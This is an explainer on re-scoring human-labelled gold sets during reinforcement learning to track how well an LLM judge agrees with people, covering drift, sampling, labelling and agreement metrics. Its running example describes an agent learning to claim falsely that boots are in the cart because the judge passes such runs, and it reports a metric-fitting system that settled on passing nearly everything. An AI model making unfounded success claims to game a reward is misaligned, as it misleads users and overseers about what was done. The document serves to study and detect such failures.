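# Re-scoring human-labelled sets at every training iteration to track judge–human agreement

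## What is checked when a judge is re-scored against human labels

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by clicking through web pages, editing files or filling in forms. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, receives a number (the reward) for the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make highly rewarded behaviour more frequent.

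When a task has one right answer, a program can compute the reward. Many tasks don't, and rules written for them miss good results. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs of web agents and found that the hand-written rules of common benchmarks recognised only 55.9% of the runs the experts counted as successful. Developers therefore often use another language model as a judge, which reads the task and a record of the agent's actions and returns a verdict or a score.

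A judge's errors can grow during training, either because the judge changes or because the agent learns to produce outputs that the judge scores incorrectly. To check for changes in the judge, a developer can keep a set of human-labelled items and re-score them with the current judge in every round of training.

### The loop, followed through two iterations

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a web agent in this way on live websites. Its default judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives the instruction, the agent's final response, recent screenshots and the action history. A run earns a positive reward only if it follows the required format and the judge marks it successful. Repeated format errors earn a negative reward, and any other failure earns zero. A typical training run takes 43,200 judge calls, far more than anyone would read. The paper tabulates thirteen web-agent training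 pipelines, of which six take their reward from some kind of judge and four from rules.

For concreteness, take an invented agent that shops on the web. Its task is to put a pair of black hiking boots, size 42, into the cart. In iteration 1 the agent makes eight attempts, and the judge passes three of them. The algorithm that Yang and colleagues use, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

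$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ sets how strongly the update favours or discourages what the agent did in that attempt. If three attempts pass with a reward of 1 and five fail with a reward of 0, $A_i$ is about +1.29 for each pass and about −0.77 for each failure.

Suppose one of the judge's three passes is a mistake. The agent ended with "The boots are in your cart", but the last screenshot shows an empty cart. That attempt gets the same +1.29 as the two correct ones, so the update also makes the agent more likely to end with an unfounded claim. In iteration 2, the updated agent makes eight more attempts. The judge passes six, but three of those end with an empty cart. The average reward has doubled, while the number of carts containing boots has risen from two to three.

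In this example, the developer leaves the judge unchanged for the whole run. Other designs update the judge too. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model as both agent and judge. The model writes responses, scores them and then trains on the resulting preferences, so every update to the agent also updates the judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added training examples aimed at judging, but only in the first two of four iterations. The last two used only examples of good and bad responses, but training on them still changed the judge because it shared the agent's weights.

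Agents that operate graphical interfaces have separate judges that learn during training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), the WebRL system trains its reward model on the current agent's runs, so that the judge adapts as the agent behaves in new ways. *MagicGUI-RMS* (2026) has two feedback loops that improve the reward models and the agent together.

### The gold set and the check

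A gold set is a collection of human-labelled items that the developer holds out from training. For the shopping agent, an item would be the full record of one run (the task, the actions and the screenshots) and a person's judgement of whether the run succeeded. The collection of Lù and colleagues is a good example. Six experts labelled runs by four agents on five benchmarks, recording whether each run achieved the goal, whether it risked unwanted side effects and whether the agent repeated actions without making progress. A second expert also labelled part of the collection, and the two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

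Suppose the shopping agent's gold set holds 400 such records. Before training starts, the judge scores all of them and its verdict matches the human label on 320, so agreement is 80%. After each iteration, the judge scores the same 400 records again with its current weights, prompt and settings, and a script compares the new verdicts with the stored labels. If the judge was updated in between and now matches 308 labels, agreement has fallen to 77%.

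Re-scoring doesn't require the agent to repeat the shopping tasks or people to label anything again, so the only running cost is the judge calls. Yang and colleagues put the cost of their 43,200 judge calls at about 545 US dollars. At that price, a pass over 400 items costs around five dollars.

Much published work on agents compares the judge with human labels once. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann et al., 2026) reports 88% agreement between human evaluations and the GPT-4o judge that rewards its web agent. For a tool-using agent, *ParaAgent* (2026) compares the judge's verdicts with human labels on 100 runs and finds agreement of 89% on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on utility. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) uses 296 labelled phone runs to choose the judge's prompt and finds accuracy of about 90%. Each figure describes one version of the judge on one collection of outputs. If the judge later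 changes, the figure no longer applies, and finding the new level of agreement requires re-scoring a human-labelled set.

The check is easy to confuse with held-out reward, which many training runs also plot. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) applies the training judge to prompts that the agent never trained on and finds that reward rises there too. This is evidence that the agent has not merely memorised its training prompts, but it doesn't show whether the judge agrees with people, because a judge that passes empty carts will also pass them on new prompts. The paper states that it has no independent measurement of that agreement.

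### What can move the result

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) explains why re-scoring fixed items isolates changes in the judge. In Li's setting, a judge scores a deployed product's outputs, the average score falls, and the team has to find out whether the product or the judge has changed. Li's remedy is an "anchor set", a fixed collection of items with frozen human labels that the current judge re-scores at regular intervals. Because the items and labels stay constant, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels has to come from the judge, however much the product changes. The same argument applies to training, with the agent in place of the product. The agent can affect the result only through the judge, for instance when its outputs become the judge's training data.

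Li notes that re-scoring assumes the human labels remain a valid reference. If people's idea of success changes during the run, the judge may disagree with the stored labels because the labels are out of date.

"The judge" here means everything that turns a record into a verdict. It can change through training, or through a new prompt or scoring rubric. Some methods revise the rubric on purpose. *RARE* (2026), for example, rewrites scoring criteria during reinforcement learning, replacing those that no longer separate good outputs from mediocre ones. The rest of the training procedure stays the same, so a log that tracks only model weights would show no change in the judge. Some of these revisions apply only to a single training query and would never reach a held-out item, so re-scoring a gold set can detect only revisions to shared rubrics. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out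 in *PromptOps* that a prompt change that fixes known failures can also break cases the judge used to handle well.

A judge behind a commercial interface can also change without notice. Li simulated such an update by replacing one Gemini model with another and re-scoring about 1,500 chatbot responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score changed by between −0.008 (for correctness) and +0.072 (for verbosity). Giving the original model a stricter prompt had a larger effect, lowering the average helpfulness score by 0.152 and leaving only 45% of the responses with exactly the same score. Averages understate how many individual verdicts change, because increases and decreases cancel out.

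An average can also hide almost all of the damage. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the proposals shared a single score. The new version still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, and a dashboard would have continued to show plausible numbers. To rule out other changes, Zhang and Yang identified each model by its revision hash, a fingerprint of the exact weights, and fixed sampling settings and random seeds. Anyone who calls a judge "frozen" should be able to show similar controls.

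Judges are also noisy. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls, so the same judge can return different verdicts on the same item. Temperature 0 should remove this randomness but often does not. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the flip rate, a measure of how often repeated trials on one question disagree, fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0 for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested newer models by repeating the grading of law-exam answers three times at temperature 0, and found that Claude 4.6 Opus was practically deterministic while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro were not.

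Suppose an unchanged judge scores a 400-item gold set twice and 8% of its verdicts differ between the two passes. Each of the 32 changed verdicts is as likely to create a match with the human label as to destroy one, so the number of matches will typically shift by about six ($\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$), or 1.4 percentage points of agreement.

### Why a frozen judge always gets the same result

With none of these causes present, the weights, prompt and rubric are the same and decoding is deterministic. The judge must then return the same 400 verdicts in iteration 50 as in iteration 1, so agreement stays at 320 of 400. By iteration 50, the shopping agent may have stopped shopping and started making confident closing claims instead, all of which the judge passes. The gold set contains none of those runs, so the unchanged agreement carries no information about how well the judge rates what the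 agent now does.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found judges that gave nearly the same scores when they repeated the task, though some scored too high and others too low.

Re-scoring a frozen judge is still useful for checking that the judge hasn't changed. An occasional check is enough for a model on the developer's own machines, but re-scoring may be the only way to notice an unannounced update to a model behind a provider's interface. A more worrying problem is that a reward that is accurate on a fixed benchmark can fail once training moves the agent to new kinds of answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes this risk, although its own frozen reward did not fail this way. Detecting such a failure requires someone to label new items from the current agent's outputs.

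The literature uses "judge drift" for both problems. Li uses it for a judge that changes while the items stay the same, while Kleinkop and colleagues use it for a fixed judge that agrees less with people because the items change. The table separates the two.

| Judge | Labelled items | What can move agreement | What a fall can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Fixed | Sampling noise, or a change nobody intended | The judge is not really frozen |
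| Frozen | Fresh, from the current agent | The agent's new outputs | The judge rates the new outputs less well than the old |
| Trained | Fixed | The judge's updates | Training has made the judge worse on familiar outputs |
| Trained | Fresh, from the current agent | The judge's updates and the agent's new outputs | Something is wrong, but the cause is unclear without the fixed items |

With fresh items there is also the luck of the draw, since one batch may simply be harder than the last.

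### How exact one agreement figure is

The 400 items stand in for a much larger population of runs that the developer might have labelled, and another 400 would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. Each item counts as 1 if judge and human label coincide and as 0 if they do not. For an agreement rate $a$ on $n$ independent items,

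$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 80% agreement on 400 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 400} = 0.02$, or 2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. On the 100 runs in *ParaAgent*, the standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so the 83% for faithfulness and the 81% for utility are hard to tell apart.

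The formula assumes that items are independent, but in gold sets they often aren't. Lù and colleagues' 1,302 runs, for example, come from only 351 tasks. If a judge misinterprets a task, it will probably misjudge several of its runs, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives.

The standard error also does not measure how much agreement should vary between iterations. Every pass uses the same 400 items, so all passes share any chance effects from selecting them, and a deterministic frozen judge gives the same verdicts each time. When a trained judge drops from 320 matches to 308, the strength of the evidence for a decline depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction. The evidence is stronger if twelve verdicts became wrong and none became right than if forty became wrong and twenty-eight became right.

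## Choosing the items and collecting the human labels

Every pass over a gold set uses the same items and labels, so a mistake in either distorts the agreement figure for the whole run. Most of these mistakes are easy to avoid before labelling starts but take a lot of work to correct afterwards.

### The judgement and the people entitled to make it

The developer should first write down the judgement that the reward stands in for. For the shopping agent, it could be "at the end of the run, the cart contains the boots the user asked for and nothing else". Anyone who looks carefully at the screenshots can decide whether this is true. Whether the agent picked good boots is a separate judgement, and the people who will wear the boots should make it.

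Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that when end users have to agree with a model's decisions, the labels should come from a sample of those users. To choose between two filters for a company's chatbot, they put 50 questions on which the filters disagreed to 80 people who resembled the chatbot's users in age, education, language and country. They also warn against guidelines that try to define everything. They describe a study of television violence in which the coders had high agreement, but the coding put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would agree with.

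Some judgements take expertise that users lack. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, built judges for AI-written answers about the news. They interviewed senior practitioners, turned the interviews into written standards, and had a largely separate pool of experts apply those standards to model responses. Once the labelling protocol was final, they kept the standards fixed and adjusted only the judge. This prevents a developer from raising agreement by changing the standards to match the judge's verdicts.

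### What counts as one item

An item should be whatever the judge scores during training. If the judge passes or fails whole runs, labels on final answers alone can't be used to measure its agreement with people, because a labeller who sees only the answer "The boots are in your cart" can't check whether it's true.

Labelling time depends largely on what is being labelled. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara found that people took 54 seconds on average to label a conversation excerpt of about 600 characters. Agent trajectories (complete records of runs) take much longer. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers took 8 to 12 minutes to check each industrial agent's run for hallucinations. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators checking errors that a judge had flagged spent about 20 minutes per trajectory on one benchmark and about 30 on another, where the agents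 wrote code. At 20 minutes each, labelling 400 trajectories once takes 133 hours, while labelling 400 short excerpts takes about six.

With pairs, the labeller decides which of two outputs is better. This suits a judge that ranks outputs, and nobody has to define a pass mark. But the labeller has to read both outputs, so labelling a pair of trajectories takes nearly twice as long as labelling one, and the label doesn't show whether either output deserved to pass.

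Humans can also label the individual steps of a run. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) labels each step of its computer-use runs with the subgoal the agent was pursuing and whether it made progress. These runs can last hundreds of steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones. Step labels help to locate a judge's errors, but one label per run is enough to measure agreement when the reward is one number per run.

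### Drawing the sample

The core of the sample should be random draws from the agent's actual runs, because only these give an unbiased rate without further correction. However, random draws contain few rare cases. If people reject 5% of runs, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 rejected ones. The false-positive rate (the share of rejected runs that the judge accepts) is calculated from only those 20, so one more mistake raises it by five percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore treats a judge's accuracy on accepted items and on rejected items as two quantities, each with its own sample size.

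It makes sense to add items from classes that are rare but where errors are especially harmful, such as outputs people reject, near-ties and long trajectories. In a near-tie, a small change in the judge can reverse the reward. Nobody knows before labelling which runs people will reject, so the developer needs a proxy, such as a low score from a second judge or disagreement between two judges.

The enriched sample no longer resembles the agent's output, so an overall rate estimated from it has to be corrected. Suppose the developer sorts 10,000 runs of the shopping agent into 1,000 hard ones, which are very long or make two judges disagree, and 9,000 ordinary ones. People then label 200 random runs from each group.

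| Class | Runs in the pool | Runs labelled | Judge matches label | Agreement | Pool runs per labelled run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 200 | 180 | 90% | 45 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 200 | 140 | 70% | 5 |

The judge matches 320 of 400 labels, or 80%. But half of the labelled runs are hard, against a tenth of the pool. The corrected estimate, which *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives for human audits of model outputs, weights each class by its share of the population:

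$$\hat{a} = \sum_j W_j\,\hat{a}_j = 0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.88$$

Here $W_j$ is the share of class $j$ in the pool and $\hat{a}_j$ is the agreement measured within that class. Counting each ordinary item as 45 runs and each hard item as 5 gives the same result. Each weight is the inverse of the item's chance of selection, so the developer has to store that chance with the item. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) uses this weighting for administrative texts, which it sorts into six classes by how three language models voted on them.

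Compared with 400 purely random runs, enrichment raises the standard error of the overall figure from 1.6 points to 1.9. But it lowers the standard error for hard runs from about 7 points to 3.2, because a random sample would have contained only about 40 of them.

The log should also show the agreement rate for each class separately. If a later version of the judge matches only 120 of the 200 labels on hard runs, agreement on those runs falls from 70% to 60%, but the weighted rate falls only from 88% to 87%, which is easy to overlook.

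*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) did this with real data. Two judges, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, scored 3,000 answers to financial questions and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus 252 answers on which the judges agreed. After weighting, the DeepSeek judge agreed with the human on 91.4% of verdicts. The human sided with it on about three-fifths of the disagreements, which implies roughly 94% agreement on the answers where the two judges agreed. An unweighted average over the 504 labelled answers would have been about 77%.

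An enriched sample can also make a judge look too good, especially if the developer picked items by the judge's own verdicts. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used a language model to search survey answers for a type that the model found in only one answer out of ten, so it enriched its validation sample using a model's labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.91 between the model and one human rater on all 200 answers, but 0.71 on the 100 drawn at random. The interval around 0.71 runs from 0.39 to 0.93, so the size of the inflation is uncertain. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spreads its validation items over the judge's score levels and warns that the resulting statistics don't describe average agreement on raw output.

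It can also make sense to label fewer items in classes where the judge already predicts human labels well. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that this reduces labelling the most when the judge's accuracy varies widely between classes. This works for a single evaluation but is riskier for a gold set that has to last through training, because the judge may get worse in a class where it was accurate at the start. The share of items in each class also changes as the agent changes, which is one reason to add new items later.

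### Collecting the labels

Labellers should work independently and without seeing the judge's verdict. In an experiment with 410 annotators, Schroeder and colleagues tested the effect of showing people GPT-4's suggested labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4's average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels) was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions saved no time. They also tend to make annotators agree more with each other, so high agreement among the humans does not show that their labels are free of the judge's influence. The annotators were crowdworkers on a subjective task. Experts may be harder to sway, but the study did not test that.

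Labellers may know how the judge is likely to score an item even if they haven't seen its verdicts. In *The As-If Machine*, the model agreed somewhat more closely with the rater who had adapted the coding instructions into its prompt. The difference was small on the random answers (a kappa of 0.71 against 0.66), but it is a reason not to have the author of the judge's prompt supply all the labels.

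It is less obvious how much evidence labellers should see, but for a gold set they should have whatever they need to decide whether the run succeeded. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 trajectories with exactly the information that the judge receives, so that a disagreement reflects a difference in judgement. This can be too little information when the judge's scores are used as a reward. If the agent mistakenly put a second pair of boots in the cart early in the run, and the judge sees only the last few screenshots, both the judge and a labeller with the same screenshots will miss the error. Agreement will look high while the agent collects reward for failed runs.

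Ideally, several people label every item. On a limited budget, this means labelling fewer items, and the right balance depends on the size of the drop the developer wants to detect. At the least, several people should label a random subset. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 responses and a second expert independently labelled 100 of them. This overlap helps developers interpret the agreement between judge and humans. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), two people labelled the same 30 items and reached a kappa of only 0.40 with each other. The judge's kappa with the human annotators on those items was 0.41 to 0.47. Without the comparison between humans, these low values would have suggested that the judge alone was at fault, though 30 items are too few to settle the matter.

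The overlap should be a random sample of the whole set. In *Counsel*, all the annotators labelled the first 15 trajectories and then divided up the rest. This is a good way to train annotators, but their agreement on the first batch may differ from their agreement after practice.

Many teams have annotators discuss the items they labelled differently. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine annotators first labelled 931 trajectories independently, with two to four people on each, and any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time on average. They then discussed the conflicts and settled on one label for each trajectory. Discussion catches plain errors, such as an overlooked screenshot, and can also improve the instructions. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), small groups who discussed their disagreements produced five new guidelines for labelling toxic comments and six for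 rating word similarity.

Discussion erases the record of how divided the annotators were. An item that split them two to one ends up looking the same as one on which all three agreed. The final labels are also no longer independent opinions, since one confident speaker may have decided several of them. Kraus and Kroll would resolve disagreements that come from carelessness or unclear instructions and preserve those that come from people's different experiences and beliefs. A developer can do both by saving the first votes before anyone talks. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends publishing the individual annotations alongside the agreed ones. The limit that human disagreement sets on a judge can only be calculated from the individual annotations.

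Some items should stay unresolved. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators usually reached a consensus in discussion, but they kept "No consensus" as a possible final label. They used "Cannot say" when they agreed that the recording didn't contain enough information. Keeping both labels in a gold set helps separate items where the standard is contested from items where the record is incomplete.

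### Keeping the set away from the judge

A judge that has learned from the gold items will agree with their labels whether or not it agrees with people in general. It can learn from them through training, prompt tuning or few-shot examples (labelled cases that the developer pastes into the prompt). *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 of its 30 labelled items as few-shot examples and tested the judge on the other 10. *AutoRefine* (2026) uses three collections for a judge of computer code. One supplies the disagreements that a language model uses to rewrite the judge's prompt, another is used to select the best prompt, and the third provides the reported result.

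Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, show in detail why the separation matters. They improved an agent by letting it write and revise its own "skills", but assumed that no reliable metric for its work existed. Their system therefore builds one out of small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of defect, such as code that crashes or a report with uncited claims. It fits the metric to only ten reference items, five good and five bad. A candidate metric $e$ receives the score

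$$S(e) = A_{\text{dev}}(e) \cdot A_{\text{train}}(e)^{w} - \lambda\, C(e)$$

where $A_{\text{dev}}$ is its agreement with the labels of the ten items, $A_{\text{train}}$ its agreement with the majority of detectors on unlabelled outputs, and $C$ its size. The constants $w$ and $\lambda$ are small. A separate set of 40 to 48 items serves as the audit, and the metric never reads it. The labels are not human judgements (a language model produced those of the ten items by comparing outputs with reference solutions), but the arrangement carries over directly to a judge and a gold set.

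On database queries, the score $S$ rose during fitting even though agreement on the audit set was only 50%, down from 85% with an earlier prompt. With the earlier prompt, most of the agent's failures were queries that did not compile, which detectors catch easily. After the researchers improved the prompt, the agent succeeded much more often, and the remaining failures were queries that ran without errors but returned wrong values.

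In another test, on report writing, Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tie the metric to the ten items, including a rule against metrics that give every output the same verdict. In all three repetitions, the system settled on a metric that had a perfect score but passed 94% to 100% of the outputs it graded.

Ten items were enough for fitting on the report task, where metrics chosen with only four to eight of them did about as well on the audit set as metrics chosen with all ten. Ten would be far too few for an audit, because a single verdict would move the score by ten percentage points. Even with 40 to 48 items, the researchers estimated the noise in the agent's score at nearly five points per round. The part of the system that revises the agent's skills also uses their audit set to decide when to undo a change, and every decision based on a gold set makes the set a little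 less independent.

Labelling the test items last helps to prevent leaks. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), two annotators labelled 60 dialogues, 30 for developing the judge's prompt and 30 for testing it. The test dialogues came from experimental conditions not used in development, and the annotators labelled them only after the prompt was final. All five candidate judges scored higher on the test half than on the development half, probably because the test dialogues were easier. Comparing two halves drawn from different conditions therefore can't measure how much a judge has overfitted.

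Near-duplicates also cause leakage. Ye and colleagues removed every calibration example that duplicated a test item. For agents, exact matching isn't enough, because eight attempts at the boots task give eight different records. If seven go into the judge's training data and one into the gold set, the judge has already learned how people assess that task. The developer should divide the data by task instead of by run, and look for tasks that differ only in a name, size or colour. When the agent and judge share weights, the agent shouldn't train on the gold tasks either.

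### Recording versions

A developer can compare agreement figures from different iterations only if they know what stayed the same. Each missing record makes later comparisons harder to interpret in a different way.

| Missing record | What the developer sees later |
|---|---|
| Items and their chances of selection | Agreement rises because someone removed broken records, and nobody can calculate an overall rate |
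| Labelling guidelines | The judge seems worse on newer items, whose labels follow a different standard |
| Judge prompt | Agreement jumps between two iterations although the judge's weights did not change |
| Decoding settings | Verdicts change between passes, or a shorter output limit cuts off the judge's answers |

The prompt can greatly change a judge's preferences. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare reports from the improved agent with reports from the original one. With a generic prompt, the model preferred the new reports in 12.6% of decided pairs, because it penalized tags that the task required. After the researchers explained the format in the prompt, the same model preferred the new reports in 77.0% of decided pairs, although the reports were unchanged.

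The program that converts the judge's text into a verdict needs a version as well. In the study of deceptive agents, one judge sometimes returned malformed output, and the program counted those cases as "no lie". If a developer changes such a rule during a run, agreement will change even though the judge gives the same answers as before.

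## Choosing the agreement metric

Each pass over the gold set yields hundreds of verdicts, which the developer must summarize in one number to track across iterations. The choice of metric matters because the same change in a judge can sharply lower one agreement metric and slightly raise another.

### One judge, 400 runs

Suppose people have labelled 400 runs of the shopping agent, passing 320 and failing 80. At the start of training, the judge wrongly passes 24 runs and wrongly fails 24. Several iterations later, it wrongly passes 48 and wrongly fails only 4.

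| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass (true positives, TP) | 296 | 316 |
| Judge passes, people reject (false positives, FP) | 24 | 48 |
| Judge fails, people pass (false negatives, FN) | 24 | 4 |
| Both reject (true negatives, TN) | 56 | 32 |

Percent agreement is the share of the $n$ items on which the judge and the human label coincide:

$$p_a = \frac{TP + TN}{n}$$

It falls from 352/400 = 88% to 348/400 = 87%, which is easy to dismiss as noise. But the judge has become much more lenient and now passes 364 runs instead of 320. The two directional error rates show this immediately:

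$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} \qquad \text{false-negative rate} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}$$

The false-positive rate doubles from 24/80 = 30% to 48/80 = 60%, while the false-negative rate falls from 7.5% to 1.25%. Agreement barely changes because the judge wrongly passes 24 more items but wrongly fails 20 fewer.

On a fixed gold set, the number of runs that people pass never changes, so these two rates determine all four counts and therefore every other pass–fail metric. Kappa, AC1 and the other metrics add no information because they differ only in how they weight the two kinds of error.

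### Correcting for chance

When most items pass, two raters can agree often without any skill. *Assessing Agreement Using Cohen’s Kappa* illustrates this with a panel that reviewed whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases, but two reviewers who each called 80% of cases appropriate at random would agree on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$.

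Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Cohen introduced it in 1960, and Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, review the many variants that followed. If people pass a share $h$ of the items and the judge passes a share $j$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = hj + (1-h)(1-j)$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At the start of the example, the judge and the human labellers each pass 80% of the runs, so chance agreement is 68% and kappa is 0.20/0.32 = 0.63. Later the judge passes 91% of the runs, which raises chance agreement to 74.6% and lowers kappa to 0.124/0.254 = 0.49.

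Kappa is known to fall when one class is much larger than the other, even if the raters are no less accurate. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives this for raters who are right equally often on both classes. Their percent agreement doesn't depend on how common each class is, but their kappa approaches zero as one class's share approaches 100%. For example, a judge that matches the human label on 90% of the runs people pass and 90% of those they reject has a kappa of 0.80 if people pass half of the runs, but 0.43 if they pass 95%.

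This prevalence paradox can make kappa drop on fresh slices, but not on a core set, where the human labels stay the same. As the agent improves, people pass more of its runs in the fresh slices, and kappa falls even if the judge makes errors at the same rates as before. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, add that kappa typically has a large standard error when the classes are very uneven. If the gold set contains extra rejected runs, the developer should apply the selection weights from the previous section to the four counts before calculating kappa.

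Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy. His paper has an example in which two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. Both say yes for 118 people, they disagree on 7, and they never both say no. They agree 94% of the time, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet argues that such metrics overestimate how much agreement is due to luck. In his model, raters agree by luck only when at least one of them guesses, and a guess produces agreement half the time. He estimates the frequency of guessing from how evenly the ratings spread over the two classes. With $\bar{p}$ as the average of $h$ and $j$, this estimate is $4\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, and half of it is the chance term:

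$$AC1 = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$$

For the 125 people, AC1 is 0.94. This seems more sensible than a negative number, but it hides the two cases where the first rater says no. If the first rater is a person and the second is a judge, the judge says yes in both cases, so its false-positive rate is 100%. Two cases prove little, but they are the only evidence of whether the judge can recognise a failure.

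The 400 runs show the same problem. As the judge becomes more lenient, $\bar{p}$ rises from 0.80 to 0.855, the chance term falls from 0.32 to 0.248, and AC1 goes from 0.824 to 0.827. The formula treats a high share of passes as a sign that the raters rarely guess, but a judge that learns to pass everything also produces a high share of passes. AC1 is therefore a poor choice for an alarm during training, though it can describe agreement between careful human raters when one class is rare.

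The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones:

$$MCC = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation equals kappa when the judge passes as many items as people do, as at the start of the example. Otherwise kappa is closer to zero, because it penalises a difference in pass rates more heavily. In the example, the Matthews correlation falls from 0.63 to 0.54. A study of debate training, described in a later section, also uses this metric.

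Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For pass–fail labels, $D_o$ is the share of disagreements, and $D_e$ is the chance that two labels drawn from the pooled labels of all raters differ. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and other definitions of disagreement extend it to grades and scores. This makes it useful for measuring agreement among several labellers. However, it treats all raters as interchangeable, and a judge is not interchangeable with the people it stands in for.

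The last column of the table adds a judge that passes all 400 runs.

| Metric | Start | Later | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 88% | 87% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 | 0.48 | −0.11 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.63 | 0.54 | undefined |
| AC1 | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.756 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| False-negative rate | 7.5% | 1.25% | 0% |

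A judge that passes everything is useless as a reward, but if humans passed 80% of the items, it reaches 80% agreement and an AC1 of 0.76. The Matthews correlation is undefined for this judge because its denominator is zero. Some programs return 0 and others return an error value, which a plotting script may silently skip, so the developer should check how their own tools handle this case before training starts.

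### Why wrong passes do the most damage

The judge's two kinds of error have different effects on an agent trained to get the judge's pass. When the judge fails a good run, the agent loses a reward and learns more slowly, but it can still earn reward from good runs that the judge passes. Wrong passes become more common during training, as the empty carts did in the first section's example.

The harm also depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose the agent moves on to harder tasks, where people would reject 800 of every 1,000 attempts, and the judge's error rates stay the same as on the gold set. At its initial error rates, the judge would reward 185 good attempts and 240 bad ones. At the later rates, it would reward about 198 good attempts and 480 bad ones, so the share of rewards going to bad attempts would rise from 56% to 71%. Agreement on these attempts would fall from about 75% to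 52%, although it fell by only one point on the gold set.

The false-negative rate still belongs in the log, because a judge that fails everything has a false-positive rate of zero, yet the agent learns nothing from it.

### Grades on an ordered scale

Many judges give grades, for example from 1 to 5. Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, therefore introduced a version that gives partial credit. If $p_{kl}$ is the share of items that people grade $k$ and the judge grades $l$, the version with quadratic weights is

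$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k,l} (k-l)^2\, p_{kl}}{\sum_{k,l} (k-l)^2\, p_{k\cdot}\, p_{\cdot l}}$$

where $p_{k\cdot}$ is the share of items that people grade $k$, and $p_{\cdot l}$ the share that the judge grades $l$. An error of one grade costs 1 and an error of four grades costs 16. Linear weights, $|k-l|$, punish large errors less severely.

Cicchetti and Fleiss found in simulations that weighted kappa suits ordered ratings and needs at least 20 to 100 cases to be usable, depending on the number of grades (*Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic*). Detecting a small drop in agreement takes many more cases.

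Squaring removes the sign of each error, so weighted kappa can't show whether the judge has become too generous or too strict. The developer should also log the share of items the judge grades higher than the human did and the share it grades lower.

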